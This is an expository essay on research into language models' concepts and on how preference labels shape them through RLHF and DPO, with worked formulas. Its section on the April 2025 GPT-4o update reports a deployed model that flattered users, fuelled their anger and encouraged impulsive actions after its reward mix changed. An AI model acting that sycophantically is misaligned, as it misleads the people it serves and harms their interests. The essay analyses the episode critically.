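*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared 21 models with Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Existing programs had already turned Wikidata entries into vectors, placing linked entries close together. The researchers took 20,000 common English words, used 16,000 to fit a linear map from a model's word vectors to the Wikidata vectors, and tested the map on the other 4,000. With the best model, an embedding model from the GPT-3 family, the correct entry was among the 50 nearest to the mapped vector for more than 60 per cent of the test words, compared with 1.25 per cent by chance. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones of the same family. The map was less accurate for words with four or more meanings than for words with one, as one would expect if a single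 vector has to represent both the animal and the club called a bat.

Christiansen and colleagues found that many relations people recorded in Wikidata can be recovered from word vectors, to within a neighbourhood of 50 words out of 4,000. This result supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that language models partially understand language. The conference version of the paper has a more careful title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*.

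Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They used the names of 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools in three tasks: listing each thing's features, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. From the answers to each task, they calculated a map that places similar things close together. The maps from human answers agreed well. One accounted for 72 to 96 per cent of the variation in another, even though Belgian students had listed the features in Dutch and American online workers had done the other tasks in English.

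GPT-3's map from its feature lists accounted for 78 to 89 per cent of the variation in the human maps, so that map is quite similar to the human ones. Its map from ratings accounted for only 14 to 51 per cent, and for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own other maps. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. However, GPT-3's maps from features and from choices shared 72 per cent of their variation, which equals the lowest figure for people. Most of the incoherence therefore comes from the rating task, and an early model that used a seven-point scale badly would produce the same pattern even if its concepts were stable.

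### Categories, typical members and compression

Knowing a category also involves knowing which examples are more typical of it. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a chair more typical furniture than a rug. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised two of her studies and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, together covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared this data with more than 40 open models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

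To test whether the models group words as people do, they took a vector for each word and ran k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector is close to the centre of its cluster. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories but gave the procedure no labels. They scored the match between clusters and human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, with an average of about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the model and about 0.55 at each model's best layer.

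Model size hardly affected the score. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that reads the words on both sides of a position, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe also rivalled recent language models, so the agreement requires little more than information about which words occur together. The agreement also appears early in training. In OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

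The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how closely the vector for each item, such as "robin", aligned with the vector for its category, such as "bird", and checked whether more typical members aligned more closely. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that separated the categories best gave even weaker correlations.

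Their best-known claim is that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. It rests on a score adapted from information theory, in which lower is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n꜀ log₂ n꜀

Here n is the number of items and n꜀ is the number in cluster c. Complexity is how much information, in bits, an item's cluster gives about which item it is. It is zero if everything is in one cluster and highest if every item has its own. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. The weight β was 1.

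Suppose a model placed four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the bat at 2 and the dog at 6.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; bat and dog | 1.00 | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| Robin, sparrow and bat; dog | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

By this score it is better to group the bat with the birds, although a zoologist would group it with the dog.

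Shani and colleagues found that clusters from every model had a lower L than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. They infer that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly. But k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest distortion, which is one of the two terms in L. The human categories are only lists of words, so their distortion has to be calculated with vectors from another source. Almost any grouping made for another purpose, even a correct one, would have a higher L than the k-means clusters. They also found no correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They take this as a sign that efficiency differs from ability, but it is also a reason to doubt that L measures anything important about a model's concepts. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence that models'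 concepts differ from people's.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, came to a far more favourable conclusion, partly because they gave models a definition instead of a bare word. In their reverse-dictionary task, the prompt contains a few descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model has to produce "moon", and the researchers record its representation just before it answers. This avoids the problem with "bat", because the description makes clear which kind is meant.

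Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, which had only been pretrained. It produced the exact word 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24. The researchers also planted a misleading example that paired the test description with a random string. When that was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. A model that only looked up the nearest matching description would have kept copying the string.

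They then compared the representations with human judgments:

- On a standard set of word pairs, the rank correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, another word-embedding program.
- For features such as the speed of animals, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.
- When people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, the representations predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time. Chance is 33 per cent, FastText managed 43 per cent, and disagreement between people limits any predictor to about 68 per cent.

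The last result looks weaker on the scale that Garg proposed for probes. The model's score was 37 per cent of the way from FastText's score to the level of human agreement. Its errors were concentrated where people had chosen by colour or texture, which text describes poorly.

Xu and colleagues also used the model's representations to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the same things. For each small region of the scan, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the measured response from the model's vector. The predictions worked across much of the visual system and explained considerably more of the activity than FastText's did. In the early visual areas, which process simpler visual properties, vectors derived from human similarity judgments explained more than the model's. A successful fit means that the model and the brain distinguish many of the same things, though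 not necessarily in the same way.

The two studies from 2025 conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and colleagues sorted items into categories with 91 per cent accuracy, but they used human labels to compute each category's average vector, then assigned each item to the nearest one. Shani and colleagues clustered items with k-means, without labels. The behavioural tests of LLaMA3-70B did not include typicality, so they do not contradict the weak correlations with human typicality judgements, although better prompts might improve those correlations. Xu and colleagues also leave open whether a model's concepts are coherent across tasks. The relations among LLaMA3-70B's concepts hardly changed once it had 24 examples, but this was only tested within one task, whereas GPT-3 had been inconsistent between tasks. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these representations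 when they generate ordinary text.

### Do models converge on one structure?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on text and models trained on images converge on the same statistical model of reality, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. Huh and colleagues expect this convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

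They measured agreement by comparing neighbours. For a captioned photograph, they found the k photographs that a vision model places closest to it and the k captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours in common, averaged over all the photographs:

score = average of |image neighbours ∩ caption neighbours| / k

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 3. If the vision model puts a lighthouse near a harbour, a cliff and a beach, while the language model puts its caption near those of the harbour, the cliff and a church, the lighthouse scores two thirds. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. With ten neighbours chosen from about a thousand photographs, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining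 mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

Their theory extends the account of word co-occurrence. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one sentence, with no information lost, co-occurrence would be the same in images and sentences. Suitable models of either would then learn vectors whose inner products match the same table of PMI values. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. The theory therefore predicts that more detailed captions will increase agreement between image and language models, and in a preliminary test they did.

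*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, some measures correlate the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. On these measures, even unrelated models score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions in their vectors relative to the number of items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 chances of a high score.

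Their correction is to shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time, τ, becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. If the raw score is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that uses all pairs. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which things are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once, since they contrast nearby items with all items and also relations with distances.

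Superposition, the overlap of features within a layer, causes another artefact, which works in the opposite direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with identical features can look different because the features overlap differently in each. If both networks compress the same 1,000 features into 100 units at random, their expected similarity is only about 0.09 on common linear measures. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress them less. A low score is therefore poor evidence that two systems have different concepts.

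Liu, Issa and colleagues recommend comparing models by the features that sparse autoencoders recover, and report that pairs of vision models agree more when compared this way. However, they trained the autoencoders for each pair to produce a shared code from which each model's activity could be rebuilt. That training may create some of the agreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it weakens for newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it persists if the captions are clean and informative, although text and vision models still agree with each other far less than models of the same kind do. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the data themselves prevent any linear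 map from fully aligning text and vision representations, and that scale won't fix this. Rougher maps can still retrieve the right picture for a word.

Where models converge, that is good evidence that the structure comes from the data rather than the quirks of one network, but weaker evidence that the structure is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the findings are compatible with models developing similar useful structures. Models trained on the same English text would also all associate skiing with December, even though Chile's ski season is in the middle of the year.

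### Definitions, examples and unfamiliar games

A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it, which similarity scores do not test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but after a correct definition they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example or edit one to fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

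Teachers can test people with a few questions because someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. The researchers argue that exams written for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. The models broke definitions they had just given, which is a more serious failing than a low typicality score. Some failures may have narrower causes. Rhyme, for example, is unusually hard for a model that reads tokens because it has no direct access to sounds. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

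Newer systems have done well on tasks where reciting a definition is no help. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects any developer's model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, but only the first result is directly comparable with other models' scores.

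The difference between the two scores suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping track of a long game. The extra features are also human-defined structure, so the higher score is not due to the model alone. Even the lower score is hard to explain as recall of familiar categories. But it does not show whether the model found a general rule for each game or many local rules, like those Othello-GPT apparently found for its board.

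### Whether a genuine concept has to be a human one

Some of these studies find that a model's concepts differ from ours and conclude that the model does not really understand. That inference is unreliable even for people. Xu and colleagues note that people born blind know about colours mostly by inference and differ markedly from sighted people in what they know, yet nobody concludes that a blind person has no concept of a banana. A difference may also come from the measurement, as superposition shows, or from a difference in purpose, as when cooks and botanists classify tomatoes differently, both for good reasons.

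Conversely, a model's concept that matches a human one is not necessarily genuine. Word2vec matches human categories about as well as recent language models do, but it can do almost nothing with them. Agreement shows that a model can learn the categories from text, but only the tests of use and transfer can show whether it has the concept in a fuller sense.

A difference between a model's concepts and people's is a flaw when it causes errors that researchers can check without relying on human categories. For example, placing bats near birds is reasonable if the model is representing which animals fly, but it is a flaw if it leads the model to answer that bats lay eggs.

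## How human labels change a model's behaviour

A pretrained model that has learned a lot about bats may still respond to a question about them with another question, because web pages with one question often have several. It may also repeat common mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people hold. Developers want a model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. They use labels to raise the probability of some answers that the model could already give and lower the probability of others.

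### From choices to scores

RLHF usually has three stages. In the first, labelers write example answers to prompts, and developers train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. This gets the model to answer questions instead of continuing them.

Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In the second stage, the model therefore produces several answers to the same prompt and labelers choose between them. Developers use these choices to train the reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single score, r, instead of probabilities for the next token. The standard assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

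P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer that scores one point higher wins 73 per cent of the time. For each pair, training reduces the penalty

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose 70 per cent of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The average penalty is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.7, so the reward gap, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

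This gap measures how consistently labelers chose A over B, not how much better A is. A spelling mistake in B that everyone notices may produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that only some labelers recognise. Adding the same amount to both scores also leaves the gap unchanged, so two excellent answers can have the same gap as two terrible ones.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers never see most of these answers. If the model drifted far from the kind of text that the labelers judged, the scores would become unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was after the first stage:

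objective = average reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's answers, where π is the probability of an answer under the model in training and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

### How far labels move the model

The best possible probabilities under this objective have a simple formula. Each answer contributes r − β ln(π/π_ref). If this quantity were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would raise the total. At the optimum it is therefore the same for every answer, which gives

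π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, the odds are

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose A and B are the only two answers, and the reference model gives B four times as often as A, so A has a probability of 20 per cent. The labelers' 70–30 split in favour of A gives a reward gap of 0.85. With β at 0.5, the exponential of the gap divided by β is about 5.4, which raises A's odds from 0.25 to 1.36 and its probability to about 58 per cent. With β at 0.1, the exponential is about 4,800, and A's odds rise to about 1,200 to 1.

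The table sets B's reward to zero and A's to 0.85, and compares three probabilities that the model could give to A.

| Probability of A | Average reward | KL | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 58% | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 0.85 | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

When the penalty for diverging from the original model is large, a model that is nearly certain of the majority's answer scores worse than one that hasn't changed. When the penalty is small, the nearly certain model scores higher, and the answer that 30 per cent of labelers preferred practically disappears. The objective does not reward the model for reproducing the labelers' 70–30 split. In effect, it raises their odds of 7 to 3 to the power 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty, so a β of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power.

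The result also depends on the pretrained model. If the reference model had given A four times as often as B, the same labels at a β of 0.5 would have led the trained model to give A about 96 per cent of the time instead of 58. Because the formula multiplies the reference probability, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. For an answer that is merely very unlikely, the formula predicts a larger increase than training produces in practice. At a β of 0.1, it predicts that an answer that starts a million times less likely than its rival would become about equally likely if 80 per cent of labelers preferred it. But the model would almost never write that answer during training, so the reward model would almost never score it. This is one reason researchers dispute whether post-training adds any ability.

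Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which equals β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because a choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue in models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so a small β magnifies a split opinion in DPO too.

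Real training may not reach the optimum, and real reward models make mistakes, so the example is more useful for understanding how the parts interact than for estimating the probabilities of any actual chatbot.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early use of the procedure is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made from OpenAI's GPT-3 and presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Both models are long obsolete, but few later developers have described their labeling as fully.

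OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model had 175 billion.

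Labelers preferred answers from the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the tuned model 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to imitate. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the tuned models added information that was not in the text in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The tuned models did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and they got worse at some standard benchmarks until the researchers mixed pretraining text into the last stage of training.

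Labelers judged how well each model did what customers asked, which GPT-3 often didn't attempt, so these results don't mean that the small model knew more. More than 96 per cent of the training data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet the tuned models sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. The labels probably taught the models a general habit of following instructions, which they could apply to what they had already learned, since so few labels could hardly have taught a model another language.

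Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on collections of public language tasks, one on FLAN and the other on T0, with about a million examples each. Both did slightly worse than the version trained only on the 13,000 prompts with labelers' example answers. This is an early case of a small, well-chosen set beating a far larger one, although the larger sets were at a disadvantage because they concentrate on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests.

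Labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. If every comparison had split them in the same proportion, about 84 per cent would have chosen the same answer each time. A second group, who had neither supplied training data nor taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time and also preferred InstructGPT. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6 per cent. The learned preferences therefore carried over to other people, but both groups came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues said that they had aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

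### Labelers who disagree with themselves

The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as a noisy sign of a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that such a preference always exists. They draw on survey research, including work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later.

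The same person can give very different ratings to identical or reworded text. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings from the same person were more than 30 points apart.

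Random inconsistency of this kind would weaken the preference shown by the labels without reversing it. Suppose 90 per cent of considered judgments favoured A, but a fifth of all labels were coin flips. Then 82 per cent of the labels would favour A, and the reward gap would shrink from 2.2 to 1.5. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency also shifts labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

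That figure needs some caution. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters per prompt. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, but also for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. With panels of five, some close verdicts will change whichever group is used. The measure of inconsistency is also rather crude. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. But some privacy prompts are worse than others, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them looks less consistent than one who rates them all as very harmful. The reactor and "Hello" examples are much better evidence that some labels reflect no stable view.

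PluriHarms covers only English prompts and raters in the United States, who judged users' requests rather than models' replies. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They couldn't predict inconsistency from people's demographics, politics or psychological traits, so developers can't simply screen for it when hiring. Asking labelers to rate some items twice would reveal it, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a light version of this check would add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost.

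### Labelers who disagree with each other

Stable preferences can still differ between groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Raters scored the same answer differently in about 85 per cent of cases. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal.

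The researchers then tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups. Models tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those tuned on men's, and models tuned on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote for each answer. But the 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 answers, so a majority vote leaves at most a third as many training examples, and some of the benefit of keeping every rating may come from the additional data.

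A majority vote can also hide that people would accept several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's year of independence. Either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia in its wider form was created, can be an acceptable answer. They tested 107 prompts with three answers each. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each answer. At least two answers won a majority for 85 prompts (79 per cent), and a procedure that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others.

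This figure mainly shows that people often find several answers acceptable. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence that some of the discarded answers reflect a coherent local point of view. The study also did not train a reward model. In principle, a single score can handle two equally good answers by giving them the same reward, which leaves the reference model's balance between them unchanged. The harm comes from picking one winner before training, or from a β so small that it magnifies a slight difference in reward.

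### What labelers are there to do

Whether a developer should remove disagreement among labelers depends on why the developer asked them for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. The two kinds of evidence call for different treatment.

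| Role | What a labeler contributes | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The verdict that the developers would have given | People whose judgments match the developers' | As error |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge of the subject | People with relevant expertise | Mostly as error, which a vote can reduce |
| Evidence about a community | What its members think | A representative sample | As information, by keeping the proportions |
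| Authority | A decision that the developers have agreed to follow | A random, representative group | By a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because the researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases and preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which is closer to evidence. Problems arise when a developer mixes incompatible roles. For example, a company that drops labelers for disagreeing with its staff cannot credibly describe the remaining labels as the public's values.

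There is little objection to removing the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms if labelers extend the developers' judgment, but it is hard to justify if labelers represent the public. Those raters are also more permissive, so removing them would make the system stricter than the public's ratings support.

Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of labels separately: the developers' own preferences for tone, expert evidence for medicine doses, community views for offensiveness, and representative panels for political controversies. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to combine the labels into one reward. Coyne acknowledges that choosing the weights raises the same question of whose judgment should count.

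### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, a change in the mix of reward signals made ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

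The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. The frank answer leads by 0.1 if user feedback has half the weight of the main signal, but trails by 0.1 if it has three quarters. With β at 0.1, the first setting multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the frank answer over the flattering one by 2.7, and the second divides them by 2.7. These numbers are invented, since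 OpenAI did not publish its weights.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was not an independent check on the training signal, because both depended on what people liked at the time.

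The episode is good evidence that feedback can quickly change a deployed model's behaviour in a direction its developer had explicitly ruled out. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up button in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project, nevertheless thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky, in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI also conceded in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit every user.

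### What is replacing crowd labels

Crowd workers' choices are now one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's 2025 list includes whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models' behaviour. Even the example answers for the first stage may come from existing models. Three alternatives can replace much of the crowd's work, but people still define something important in each.

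An expert rubric replaces a single overall choice with a list of criteria. For a question about a medicine, a pharmacist might give three points for the right dose, two for mentioning a dangerous interaction and one for clear language. A model can then score thousands of answers against the list. An answer that gives the right dose in clear language but omits the interaction gets four points out of six. The pharmacist chooses the criteria and their weights, so the reward will reflect any mistake in those choices.

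Rating answers on separate criteria captures information that an overall choice hides. In Ali and colleagues' data, people rated about a fifth of the answers they found emotionally aware as toxic too. Coyne cites research in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall ones. But rubrics suit open-ended requests less well, because it is much harder to list in advance what makes, for example, a good story about a bear at the beach. About 57 per cent of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

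With AI feedback, a model, rather than a person, compares the answers. In constitutional AI, a version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles in ordinary prose and a model judges which answer follows them better. Early studies found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, and it costs much less. The human-defined and learned structure are unusually easy to tell apart here. People write that an answer should not be harmful, and the judging model applies the word "harmful" using what it learned from its training text. People can easily change the principle, but the model's understanding of it is not written down anywhere.

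A model can apply the same principle to every answer without fatigue, but it may also make the same errors every time, whereas the errors of many people partly cancel out. If a judging model picked the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, training on its choices with a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 58. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass disagreement instead of resolving it, since a few developers usually choose the principles. In collective constitutional AI, a representative group chooses them. Inverse constitutional AI uses a model to extract principles from people's existing choices, so any inconsistency in those choices may carry over.

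Automatic checks remove the most human judgment from the scoring of individual answers. Software can run a program against tests or compare a number with the known solution, and it gives the same result each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that rewards based on such checks may make human preferences less central, but expect preferences to remain important for safety, personalisation and evaluation, where no program can determine what is acceptable. Even for code, someone has to choose the tasks and write the tests, or at least approve them. A model trained only on whether its programs pass gets no reward for making them readable unless a person decides that readability matters and finds a way to score it.

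## What pretraining supplies before any feedback

Feedback can only reward answers that a model already writes at least occasionally, so some of a chatbot's ability must exist before the feedback starts. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the boldest claim about how much of it does. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning here the training that turns a model into an assistant, then only teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a few good examples should be enough to make a useful assistant.

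They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, or about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from wikiHow and online forums, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform style. They used no human preferences and no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading systems of April 2023. The workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 per cent of prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, on 65 per cent. The model also tended to beat a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

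Smaller tests on a 7-billion-parameter model suggested that the quality and variety of examples matter more than their number. Filtering forum answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions worked better than how-to questions alone. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a test of conversation. The model trained on the 1,000 examples, none of which were dialogues, failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Ten chats is a small test, but 30 dialogues could hardly have taught a model to hold a conversation from scratch.

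The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because crowd workers reward clear, well-organised answers, and the examples taught style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared 1,000 examples in the style of LIMA with 1,000 examples of one particular task, either school mathematics or questions that require several facts. The task-specific examples led to much better results. The model may have learned some mathematics after pretraining, or it may have learned a format for writing out mathematics it already knew. The hypothesis includes no criterion for distinguishing a format from a capability, so the result can be used to argue for or against it.

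### How short a program can be

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces these terms with something measurable. The complexity of a task, given a model, is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model θ

The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a model, but only a short one with a pretrained model. The definition sets no limit for "short", so the researchers report how the score rises with program length.

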